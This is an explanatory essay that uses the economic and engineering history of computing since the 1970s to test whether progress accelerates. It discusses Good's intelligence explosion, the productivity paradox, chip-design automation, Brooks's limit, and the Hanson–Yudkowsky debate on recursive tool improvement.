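# The record of computing since the 1970s as a guide to the pace of AI progress

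## What would count as acceleration, and how it is measured

Computers have become vastly cheaper since the 1970s, and networks now link nearly all of them. Economists refer to computers, software and communication networks collectively as information technology (IT). From early on, people expected progress in computers to make industry, research and incomes advance faster too. Many now expect the same of artificial intelligence (AI), so the history of IT is an obvious source of evidence. How useful that history is depends first on what "faster" means.

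Two forecasts from 1965 were equally bold about what machines would be able to do but differed on how much acceleration to expect. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *The Shape of Automation*, Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of computer science, predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected only "a continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". The economist Nordhaus (2017) quotes both in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and finds Simon's two beliefs hard to reconcile. Nordhaus thinks productivity would probably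 accelerate a great deal if computers could do everything people do.

Three years earlier, Good (1962) had sketched the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then scale up to a baby and, for a little more money, to a baby Newton. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Science would then develop explosively, which Good defined in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, so that computers would be superb only at retrieving information, but he thought it probably did not.

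Simon also had an argument for his calm. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses a 1960 essay in which Simon reasoned that people would keep the tasks they do relatively well: flexible problem-solving, using their hands and senses, and moving over rough ground. That is a good reason to expect people still to have jobs, but output could grow quickly or slowly while they do them.

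### Three speeds

I. J. Good was writing mainly about machine design and science, while Simon was writing mainly about output. People arguing about computers and AI often conflate improvements in computing, the pace of research and economic growth, and use evidence about one to settle questions about another.

Computing can improve much faster than the economy grows or research advances. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation improved by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. No economy has grown at anything like that rate, and Nordhaus says that rapid progress in computing "has no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth". People need food and other goods that computers cannot supply, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. In research, a faster computer shortens the calculation, but discovery may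 hardly speed up if the experiment that follows still takes six months. The experiment is then a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Years may also pass before any firm uses a discovery.

### Why a steady doubling is not acceleration

Simon's income forecasts are a convenient example of growth without acceleration. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he projected an average income of $14,000 a year in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, and took up a figure of $112,000 for 2046 from the economist Robert Heilbroner, a critic who feared that people would never manage to spend so much. The sum doubles every twenty years, which is steady growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. (*Automation Anxiety* (2013), by Technology Job Is No Excuse, reproduces a passage in which Heilbroner called it three per cent.) The increase over each twenty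 years gets larger, from $14,000 to $28,000 to $56,000, only because the same percentage applies to a larger income.

A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows each year by a factor of 2^(1/*T*). If *T* stays the same, so does the growth rate, however large the yearly increments become. Acceleration means that *T* gets shorter. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and acceleration bends the line upward. In computing, some of these straight lines are very steep. By Nordhaus's figures, the speed of supercomputers rose 82 per cent a year from 2007 to 2016, doubling about every fourteen months. Even a century of growth at that rate would not be acceleration, because the doubling time would stay the same.

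Good's intelligence explosion requires progress to be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last, and the first takes two years to design. If every later generation also takes two years, progress is exponential. If instead each generation designs its successor in half the time its own design took, the intervals are two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the total never reaches four years, however many generations follow. This example is not a forecast, since real design work might well get harder as the machines improve. If it gets harder exactly as fast as the designers get better, the intervals stop shrinking and progress is only exponential. If it gets harder faster than that, progress slows, even with machines designing machines.

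Acceleration requires a rising growth rate. A feedback loop, in which a technology's output is used to improve that same technology, does not by itself establish that the growth rate is rising. It also matters how long the rise lasts and what resources it takes.

### Measuring the economy

The usual measure for the economy is labour productivity, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines as inflation-adjusted output of goods and services divided by the hours worked to produce them.

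The sociologist Daniel Bell used this measure in an August 1965 essay for The New York Review of Books. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had claimed that automation was a radical break with the past and that technological change was accelerating. Bell complained that nobody had defined or measured technological change, and that output per hour was the only consistent series available. It had risen by 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3 per cent a year since the war, an apparent acceleration of half. But the largest gain, 5.7 per cent a year from 1947 to 1959, was in agriculture, and Bell attributed it to surplus workers leaving the farms for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing, where one would expect to see the effects of automation, the rate was 2.5 per cent. Bell gave no pre-war figure for manufacturing alone, so his figures don't show whether growth there had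 sped up. His method was still sound, because he checked whether the overall growth rate had risen and then looked for the source of the rise before attributing it to automation.

One letter to The New York Review of Books objected that the faster gains of the most recent years were the ones to watch, and that they would probably persist or accelerate. But US productivity growth fell in the 1970s while firms were buying many computers, a combination that economists came to call the productivity paradox. Another letter to the Review quoted Solomon Fabricant, an authority on productivity statistics, who admitted in 1965 that the problem of measuring technological change "has not yet been solved".

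Output per hour can rise simply because each worker has more equipment, as when a building firm swaps shovels for excavators. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multifactor Productivity* describes as output compared with all inputs combined, including capital as well as labour. If the firm's output rises only in proportion to its combined labour and machinery, TFP stays the same.

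To get at TFP, economists use growth accounting, which splits output growth into the contribution of each input and a remainder. An input's contribution is its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate:

growth of output = (labour's share × growth of hours) + (capital's share × growth of capital) + growth of TFP

The shares stand in for how much output would rise with 1 per cent more of each input, which nobody can observe directly. The two are equal under perfect competition, because each input then earns what it adds at the margin, but they may differ where firms have market power.

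In an invented economy, labour earns 65 per cent of income and capital 35 per cent. Hours grow by 1 per cent a year, capital by 4 per cent and output by 3 per cent. Labour contributes 0.65 percentage points to output growth and capital 1.4, which leaves 0.95 for total factor productivity (TFP). The same method works for output per hour. Capital per hour grows by 3 per cent and contributes 35 per cent of that, or 1.05 points. Adding the 0.95 points from TFP gives labour productivity growth of 2 per cent.

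The rule helps explain why rapid growth in computing can add little to economic growth. Suppose a country's stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grows by 30 per cent a year, but computers earn only 1 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.3 percentage points. If computers earned 5 per cent of national income, they would contribute a much more noticeable 1.5 points. Falling prices do not necessarily raise this share, because firms may keep the savings instead of buying much more computing.

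TFP is also an imperfect measure, because it is the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that it reflects economies of scale, a more skilled workforce and better management as well as new technology. It also includes errors in measuring the inputs. A jump in TFP growth is a sign that something changed, but it doesn't show that computers or any other invention caused it.

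### Measuring research

The closest equivalent to output per hour in research is a less well-established measure called research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort devoted to it. Suppose a field with 100 researchers improves some result by 10 per cent a year, and twenty years later it has 200 researchers and still improves the result by 10 per cent a year. Progress has been steady, but research productivity has halved. Whether the field appears healthy or in decline therefore depends on which of the two is measured.

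Progress can also accelerate just because more effort goes into it. If the field had doubled its staff and progress had gone from 10 to 15 per cent a year, the growth rate would have risen only because of the hiring, and it would stop rising when the hiring stopped. Good meant a stronger, self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. Telling the two apart requires measuring the inputs as well as the results, and data on inputs are often harder to find.

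### Gains that end and gains that renew themselves

A growth rate can rise for a decade and then fall back without anything having gone wrong. Suppose output per hour is growing at 2 per cent a year, and a new technology raises it by an extra 10 per cent in total, spread over ten years. Growth runs at about 3 per cent for that decade. By the eleventh year every firm that wants the technology has it, so growth returns to 2 per cent, but output per hour stays permanently 10 per cent higher than it would have been. Starting from 100, it reaches 134 rather than 122 after ten years, and 163 rather than 149 after twenty.

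Economists distinguish a level effect, a temporary rise in the growth rate that leaves output permanently higher, from a growth effect, a lasting rise in the rate. In the first few years the statistics look the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which is under way. This makes it hard to judge a young technology by a few good early years.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a level effect. Better lighting made nearly every kind of work easier and safer. It raised productivity while it spread, but added no further growth once workplaces had it. The paper contrasts the light bulb with the electric dynamo, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in many industries. Factories first used electricity just to replace the belts that had carried power from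 a steam engine to the machines. Later, their owners realised that machines with their own motors could stand anywhere, and rearranged the factories. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts general-purpose technologies with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers.

A general-purpose technology sustains growth by leading to further inventions. Each one, like the light bulb, has a level effect that runs its course, but the effects overlap while new inventions keep arriving. In the example above, a new 10 per cent improvement beginning every ten years would hold growth at 3 per cent indefinitely. Raising growth to 4 per cent would require the inventions to come faster or be larger, so even a general-purpose technology can bring a single rise in the growth rate followed by a long plateau.

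Baily and colleagues distinguish inventions that improve research itself, such as the compound microscope, and argue that these raise growth for longer because they make every later discovery easier. They may be right, but a single better instrument still makes research more efficient only once. For the growth rate to keep rising, research tools would have to keep improving how research tools are made, as Good's machines would, and do so quickly enough to outpace any increase in the difficulty of the problems.

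A technology can also belong to one of these classes without having shown results. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI appears to have all three features of a general-purpose technology, but that its effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

### The technologies in order

Computers were scarce when Good and Simon made their forecasts. Commentary's *Automation and the State* puts the number in use in the United States in 1963 at 20,000. The main steps since then overlap a good deal, and each is dated from when it arrived.

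| Period | Technology | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Mainframes | Large, costly machines that the staff of a whole organisation shared |
| 1960s and 1970s | Minicomputers | Smaller machines within the budget of a department or laboratory |
| 1969 to the 1980s | Academic networks | Links between research computers, beginning with the US government's ARPANET; email soon became a main use |
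| 1971 | Microprocessor | A computer's central processor on a single chip, which Intel put on sale that year |
| Mid-1970s onward | Personal computers | Machines for one user; IBM's model of 1981 helped to make them standard in offices |
| 1990s | The web | Linked pages that anyone on the internet could read, from a design by Tim Berners-Lee at the physics laboratory CERN |
| 2007 onward | Smartphones | Pocket computers with a permanent network connection, a mass market after Apple's iPhone |
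| 2022 onward | Generative AI | Programs that produce text, code and images on request, familiar to the public since OpenAI released ChatGPT |

A technology can be in use long before its effects show up in national statistics. Steam power was in use in Britain by the late eighteenth century, yet the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work Kishtainy summarises, found that the gains came only after 1830. Factories took time to build, and workers took time to move into them. The industries that used steam were also at first too small a part of the economy to move the total, however fast they improved.

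## Computers used to design better computers, 1970 to today

Progress in computing can speed up further progress more easily than in most industries, because engineers use computers to design computers. In 1970 they still designed chips largely with pencils, knives and sheets of red film. By 1990 they did most of this work on computers that earlier chips had made affordable. The pace of improvement rose around 1985, but better design tools were only part of the reason. After about 2004 the pace fell again, even though the tools kept improving.

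### The falling cost of a calculation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of computing costs, covering 253 devices. Nordhaus measured speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He rated old calculators by how long they took to add, and recent computers by their scores on standard test programs. By this measure, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

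Nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. Mechanical calculators had brought a gain of perhaps ten times over a skilled clerk. Then electronic machines arrived, and the trend broke so sharply that a statistical test dates the change to 1944, give or take a few years. Nordhaus gives the later rates as natural logarithms. As ordinary yearly falls, they come to:

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
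|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 38 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The series has two clear accelerations, in 1945 and 1985. Between them, the pace slowed gradually for thirty years, and Nordhaus could not explain why. The slowdown after 1995 is small enough to be due to chance.

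The average of 53 per cent a year for 1940 to 2014 in Nordhaus's 2017 paper is best read as growth in the amount of computing a dollar buys, which is the same as the cost of computing falling by about 35 per cent a year. If the cost had fallen by 53 per cent a year for 74 years, it would have shrunk by 24 powers of ten, but the axis of Nordhaus's chart spans only 16. Reading the figure as growth would also fit *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), in which computer power grows by 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001.

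Moore's law covers only the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches from which it is built, and not their speed or price. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, or growth of 41 per cent a year. Even if chips had followed this forecast exactly, the growth rate would have stayed constant rather than risen. When Moore wrote in 1965, the cost of computing had already been falling fast for twenty years, on machines built from vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Nordhaus estimates that from 1982 to 2001 computer performance grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law alone would imply.

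### The slowdown after 2004

For three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard of IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, it takes up a quarter of the area and uses about a quarter of the power, so a chip with four times as many transistors runs no hotter. Around 2004, engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, because too much current would leak through transistors that were supposed to be off. Raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, now meant more heat. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power as the main reason clock speeds stalled.

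Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help when a program can split its work into parts that run at the same time, but they do little for a program whose steps must run in order.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, tracked the cost of computation on ordinary processor chips to 2022. Averaged over four benchmarks, it fell by about 36 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015 and only 3 per cent a year after that. The last figure is so low because costs rose on one benchmark; on the other three they fell by 5 to 11 per cent a year. Graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI, did better. Their cost per calculation fell by about 28 per cent a year before 2015 and 17 per cent a year after.

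The apparent size of the slowdown therefore depends on how much of the world's computing has moved to graphics chips. Nobody has good data on that, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions, under which their index falls by between 4 and 17 per cent a year since 2015. They conclude that the slowdown began only in the mid-2010s, but in their own tables the logarithmic rate for every version of the index roughly halves after 2005. Even the version with the fastest fall is well short of the pace of the 1990s.

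### How chip design moved onto computers

IBM's engineers were already using computers to prepare wiring lists by about 1960, but around 1970 chips were still designed mostly by hand. Engineers calculated how a circuit should behave, built a mock-up from separate components on a board, and measured it. Draughtsmen then drew each layer of the chip at several hundred times actual size and cut the pattern into red film with a knife. A camera reduced the pattern to make the mask, the stencil through which the factory printed that layer. People checked the drawings by eye.

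Circuit simulation replaced physical mock-ups, which had become misleading because parts on a bench behave differently from microscopic parts packed side by side. In 1973, Laurence Nagel and Donald Pederson at the University of California, Berkeley, released a simulation program called SPICE. The engineer typed in a list of components and their connections. For each junction, the program set up an equation requiring the currents in and out to balance. It solved the equations together for the voltages, then moved forward by a tiny step of time and solved them again. The engineer still had to invent the circuit, choose the size of each transistor and decide which conditions to test. Computers of the time were also too slow to simulate more than a small piece of a large chip in this detail.

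Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox published a simpler method of designing chips in their 1980 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*. Until then, each factory had its own long rulebook on how narrow wires could be and how close together. Mead and Conway replaced it with a short list of rules written as multiples of a single length, lambda. A metal wire, for instance, had to be at least three lambda wide. When a factory could print finer lines, lambda got smaller and the same design shrank with it. Designers no longer needed to be experts in manufacturing, and a program could check a drawing against the rules. Designers still planned the chip and drew most of its shapes themselves, but the method was simple enough for students to design a working chip during a university course.

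Automatic layout took over much of the draughtsmen's work. Engineers built up libraries of small ready-made circuits, called cells, and a program decided where each cell should go and how to wire them together. A chip with thousands of cells has too many possible arrangements for a computer to try them all, so the programs looked for good arrangements instead of the best one. In 1983, Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues at IBM described an influential method called simulated annealing. The program swaps two cells at random and keeps the swap if the total length of wire gets shorter. It also keeps some swaps that make the wire longer, so that it doesn't get stuck in a mediocre arrangement, but it gradually stops doing this as it runs.

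People continued to place the large blocks of a chip and draw the fastest parts of microprocessors by hand. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) describes designers at Intel, Motorola and many smaller firms sitting in cubicles in front of coloured maps of wiring. The map it showed as an example covered a quarter of a millimetre on a side, and a full chip would have needed 6,400 of them. Designers had trouble even finding their way around. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning program could place the large blocks in under six hours, though other chip-design researchers disputed the paper's comparison of the program with human engineers and older software.

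Logic synthesis came into commercial use in the late 1980s, with Synopsys as the best-known supplier. Engineers had been drawing diagrams of logic gates, the small groups of transistors that compute "and", "or" and "not". With synthesis, they wrote a text saying what each part of the chip should hold after each tick of the clock, and the program chose the gates. They still had to check that the text meant what they intended, and this checking grew into the larger job. By 2001, engineers who checked designs outnumbered those who made them by two to one on microprocessor projects, according to *Design* (2001), from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a planning document for the chip industry.

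### Programming tools and Brooks's limit

Programmers had begun handing routine work to computers before 1970. High-level languages, starting with IBM's Fortran in 1957, let them write something close to ordinary algebra. A program called a compiler translated it into machine instructions and kept track of where each number was stored in memory. Programmers still chose the method and looked for mistakes. In 1973 Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs rewrote most of the Unix operating system in a high-level language, C. People could then move Unix to a new kind of computer without rewriting all of it, which made it more worthwhile to build new kinds of computer.

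Interactive time-sharing, which spread widely in the 1970s, shortened the wait for results. Programmers had been handing in stacks of punched cards and collecting the results hours later or the next day, so a missing comma could delay work by a day. Time-sharing let many people at terminals share one computer, and each got an answer in seconds. Programmers still had to work out why an answer was wrong. Harold Sackman and colleagues compared the two ways of working in an experiment published in 1968. Programmers generally found their errors in fewer hours at a terminal, but the differences between individual programmers were much larger than the difference between the systems.

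Fred Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's System/360 computers, explained in 1986 why he expected such gains to run out. His essay *No Silver Bullet* divides programming into two kinds of difficulty. The essential kind is working out precisely what the program should do, including all its cases and how they affect one another. The accidental, or incidental, kind comes from having to express this to a machine. Brooks thought that high-level languages had multiplied productivity at least fivefold by removing incidental work. Time-sharing also removed incidental work, by shortening programmers' wait for the computer to respond, but shortening it further stops helping once the delay is too brief to notice. He predicted that no single new technique would bring a tenfold gain in productivity within ten years.

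His argument rests on simple arithmetic. If incidental work takes up a share *a* of a programmer's time and a tool makes that work *s* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

If incidental work takes up a share *a* of a programmer's time, even a tool that eliminates it can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain would require incidental work to take up at least nine tenths of the programmer's time, and Brooks doubted that it still did. Each successful tool also leaves less incidental work for the next one to remove. In a hypothetical 100-hour job with 80 hours of incidental work, a tool that makes that work five times faster cuts the total to 36 hours, a gain of 2.8 times. A second tool that makes the remaining incidental work five times faster cuts the total to about 23 hours, a further gain of only 1.6 times.

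The computer scientist David Harel objected in *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992) that Brooks's test was too strict because it considered only one technique and ten years, and that many improvements over a longer period could add up to a great deal. That is fair, but Brooks's argument allows for a series of modest gains, and such a series is not acceleration. A more serious weakness is that Brooks's limit holds only for tools that leave the essential part of the work to people. He considered the AI of his day and doubted that it would take over that part.

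### More transistors than engineers could handle

Spencer and Seitz report an industry estimate that in the 1990s the complexity of chips was growing by about 60 per cent a year, while designers' productivity was growing by about 20 per cent. At those rates, a design team would have to become almost eighteen times larger within ten years to fill a chip with new circuitry. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, reports that SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, warned in 1997 of 40 per cent growth in complexity and 20 per cent growth in productivity, which would require a team nearly five times larger after ten years.

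Growth of 20 per cent a year is good by the standards of almost any other industry, and much of it must have come from better tools. At that rate, designers' output took almost four years to double, while the number of transistors doubled in about two years or less on either estimate.

Foster points out that the industry never had the crisis it had been warned about. This was probably largely because engineers stopped designing every part of every chip. They reused blocks from earlier chips, bought others from specialist firms, and filled much of the extra space with memory, which repeats the same small pattern millions of times. Firms also hired more engineers, and AMD and Intel came to use design teams of 500 people.

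Designing the main chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million in 2001. That year's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors estimated that it would have cost $342 million, or 23 times as much, with only the methods of 1993. This implies that design methods improved by almost 50 per cent a year, far above the 20 per cent in the warnings. The two rates are hard to compare, because the higher one comes from a model of one chip and counts the reuse of old blocks as an improvement in method. In addition, a maker limited to the 1993 methods would have settled for a simpler chip rather than pay $342 million. Even with this estimate, the roadmap called the cost of design the greatest threat to the industry's continued progress.

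### Where the acceleration of 1985 came from

The faster pace after 1985 coincided roughly with the arrival of automatic layout and logic synthesis, but the timing alone does not show that these tools caused it. The best evidence for a working feedback loop is a change in how engineers designed processors. In the 1970s, engineers gave processors increasingly elaborate instructions, partly for the convenience of people who programmed in machine code. Once compilers wrote most of that code, engineers could measure which instructions the compilers used. On the VAX, a popular minicomputer, a fifth of the instructions took up 60 per cent of the processor's internal control code but accounted for only 0.2 per cent of its running time.

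Groups at Berkeley and Stanford left such instructions out and used the space for fast memory. In 1982 and 1983 a few graduate students there produced processors that were arguably better than anything industry could build. Engineers at the company that made the VAX later estimated that the simpler approach gave about a fourfold advantage. So compilers had changed what made a processor good, and design methods like Mead and Conway's had let a handful of students build one. Microprocessor speed had been growing by about 25 per cent a year, but from the mid-1980s until 2003 it grew by about 52 per cent a year.

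A fourfold gain of this kind is a one-time increase. Spread over ten years, it adds about 15 per cent a year and nothing after that. Keeping up the faster pace took further ideas, such as executing several instructions at once, and many more transistors to carry them out. It also took money, which came from the enormous market for personal computers. Nordhaus cites Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein, who stress competition between rival kinds of computer. Part of the jump in the cost series may also come from a change in the machines it covers. The median machine in the sample had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, presumably because small personal computers had joined the mainframes and minicomputers.

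The period after 2004 is a cleaner test of whether design tools set the pace of improvement. The pace fell, even though engineers had better simulation, layout and synthesis programs than ever and faster computers to run them on. Heat had become the limit, and better chip designs could do only so much about it.

### Eighteen times the research effort

Sustaining Moore's law took a growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided the total research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, so each doubling needed about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving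 roughly every ten years.

The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. Many of the firms also made other things, and when Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's spending that matched its chip patents, the rise was eightfold. A broader count gave a factor of 26. Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but this is mostly due to the company's own growth, since it had only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971. The calculation also assumes that density grew at a constant rate. If Moore's law was slowing by 2014, research productivity fell by more than the calculation shows. The calculation would overstate the fall if the data miss some early research by firms that have since disappeared, which Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid by including companies such as Fairchild.

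Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title. After dozens of doublings, the next one adds millions of times as many transistors as the first did, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. The objection to the title is reasonable, but the question of acceleration depends on the percentage growth rate, and keeping that rate constant took almost 7 per cent more research effort every year.

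Research productivity fell even though these researchers had better computers every year and the help of simulation and design software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accordingly place semiconductors well below the threshold at which an industry's progress would speed up without more outside effort.

Much of the effort also went into parts of the process that design software hardly affected. Higher density comes mainly from factories that can print finer patterns, which depends on light sources, lenses, chemicals and very clean rooms. Software that speeds up chip layout does not make these factories any quicker to build. Spencer and Seitz note that Intel built its first factory in 1970 for less than $5 million and expected a new one to cost about $2 billion in 2000.

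### Engelbart's tools as a precedent

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the same history on the blog Overcoming Bias while debating whether a self-improving AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that would make tools, use them to make better tools, keep the best for itself and eventually outgrow everyone else. He then pointed out that somebody had already tried something similar.

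Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, argued in 1962 that computers could make people better at solving difficult problems, including how to build better computer tools. His group wrote its software and documents on its own system and improved the system as it went, a strategy he called bootstrapping. In 1968 he demonstrated the results in San Francisco, including the mouse, linked documents, on-screen editing and a shared video call. Robin Hanson argued that Engelbart had been right about what would matter, had started years ahead of almost everyone and had deliberately built tools for building tools, yet his laboratory did not pull far ahead of other organisations. They took up its ideas over the following decades, and the benefits spread through the whole economy.

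Yudkowsky replied in a post titled *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He argued that a mouse and a text editor make it easier to write ideas down and find them again, but people still have to come up with the ideas, and the tools don't change their brains. Each round of improvement therefore speeds up the next only a little. Suppose better tools make a team 10 per cent faster, the extra work yields tools that add another 1 per cent, and the round after that adds 0.1 per cent. The loop could run for ever, but the total gain would never exceed about 11 per cent. For the gains to keep growing, each round would have to add at least as much as the one before.

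The history of chip design supports Yudkowsky's explanation. Simulation, layout and synthesis tools each automated a task that engineers already knew how to specify, but engineers still had to decide what to build and check that it worked. The history also supports Hanson on who benefits. Berkeley gave SPICE away, and Synopsys sold its software to competing firms, so no chipmaker could stay ahead of its rivals for long by using better tools. Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread in much the same way. Yudkowsky thought a machine that could invent things itself would break this pattern, and neither Engelbart nor the chip designers had such a machine.

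## Business computing and slow productivity growth, 1973 to 1995

Firms in every line of business bought computers, which were getting cheaper each year. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, estimate that the quality-adjusted stock of computers in American business grew by about 32 per cent a year from 1970 to 1992, doubling every two and a half years. Over roughly the same period, growth in output per hour fell by more than half.

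*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) compares official figures for private business outside farming, which imply that output per hour grew by about 3.1 per cent a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3 per cent from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8 per cent from 1988 to 1996. Output per hour doubled in 23 years at the earlier rate, but would take nearly 60 at the 1972 to 1996 average of about 1.2 per cent. The size of the fall depends on the series. For instance, *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, starts from an earlier rate of 3.4 per cent. Later revisions, which among other things began to count software as investment, also raised the figures for the early 1990s. They cast doubt on the further slowing after 1988, but not on the large fall in the 1970s.

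In July 1987 Robert Solow of MIT, one of the founders of growth accounting, wrote in The New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line made the productivity paradox famous, and economists spent the next decade trying to explain it.

The slowdown posed two puzzles. The first was why productivity growth had fallen at all. Computers can hardly have been the cause, since they made up less than 1 per cent of the value of business equipment and buildings in the early 1970s. The fall was also larger in some other countries. Griliches (1994), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, reports that growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by 4.5 percentage points in Japan between the 1960s and the 1970s, against 2 points in the United States. Jumps in oil prices were an obvious possible cause, but oil became cheap again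 in the 1980s and productivity growth hardly recovered. The second puzzle was why so much spending on computers had done so little to make up the loss. Most of the explanations below address only the second puzzle.

### A small share of a large economy

Oliner and Sichel argue that there were too few computers to affect growth much. Computers accounted for an average of 0.6 per cent of business income between 1970 and 1992. Their stock grew by 27.6 per cent a year in the logarithmic terms that growth accountants use, or 32 per cent in ordinary terms. Multiplying the income share by the logarithmic growth rate gives a contribution of roughly 0.16 percentage points a year, out of output growth of 2.77 per cent. All other equipment and buildings contributed 1 percentage point.

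The share was so small because computers were worth little compared with everything else firms owned. A dollar's worth of computers had to earn about 37 cents a year, with 12 cents as an ordinary return and 24 cents to cover the loss of value as better machines came out. Other equipment and buildings, which lose value more slowly, had to earn only 15 cents. Although computers were common in offices, they were worth less than 2 per cent of a year's output, and a 37 per cent return on that gives the 0.6 per cent in the calculation.

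Some official statistics were also misleading. In 1993, computers made up 17.8 per cent of business investment in equipment and buildings when measured in 1987 prices, but 7.6 per cent in actual dollars. The higher figure values each 1993 machine at what the same computing power would have cost in 1987. Oliner and Sichel point out that choosing an early enough base year can produce almost any share.

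They then looked for ways the contribution could be bigger. One estimate used the labour economist Alan Krueger's finding that people who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar people who did not. The proportion of workers using one rose by 12.8 percentage points between 1984 and 1989. If all the extra pay reflected extra output, and computers alone caused it, they added 15 per cent of 12.8 points, which is 1.9 per cent over five years, or 0.38 points a year. This estimate is generous, because people also need training to use a computer, and employers may have given computers to workers who were already better paid for other reasons. Another estimate assumed that every dollar of output from computers came with a second, unmeasured dollar, and gave 0.32 points. Adding software and the wages of computer staff to the basic estimate gave about 0.4 points a year for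 1987 to 1993.

Productivity growth fell by about one and a half percentage points in the early 1970s, and even the generous estimates of computers' contribution are well short of that. Their contribution to living standards was smaller still, because much of the return on computers was spent replacing them. After subtracting that spending, Oliner and Sichel put the contribution at only 0.06 percentage points a year. In 2000, they wrote that there had never been a puzzle, just unrealistic expectations.

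David accepts the arithmetic but objects that the small size of the computer stock does not explain the bigger puzzle of slow TFP growth. That growth had fallen to 0.11 per cent a year in 1988–96, nearly 2 percentage points below its post-war pace. The calculation also assumes that computers earn the same return as other capital. If they brought wider benefits, such as new ways of working that other firms could copy, these would appear in TFP, but there was no sign of them there.

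### Output that statisticians could not see

Statisticians usually estimate an industry's output by dividing its sales by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality or a fall in price, the estimate is too low.

Griliches gives the example of generic drugs. Suppose a drug company sells 100 packs of a medicine at $10 each. A rival then introduces an identical generic at $5 and takes half the market. Patients still get 100 packs, but sales have fallen from $1,000 to $750. The price index at the time treated the generic as a separate product, so it recorded no fall in price, and the industry appeared to be producing a quarter less. Griliches thinks this may explain why the pharmaceutical industry had such poor measured productivity growth in the 1980s despite having one of the highest rates of research spending.

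The national accounts also mismeasured computer prices, treating them as constant until 1986, when a new index showed them falling by about 15 per cent a year. The change accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery of manufacturing productivity in the 1980s.

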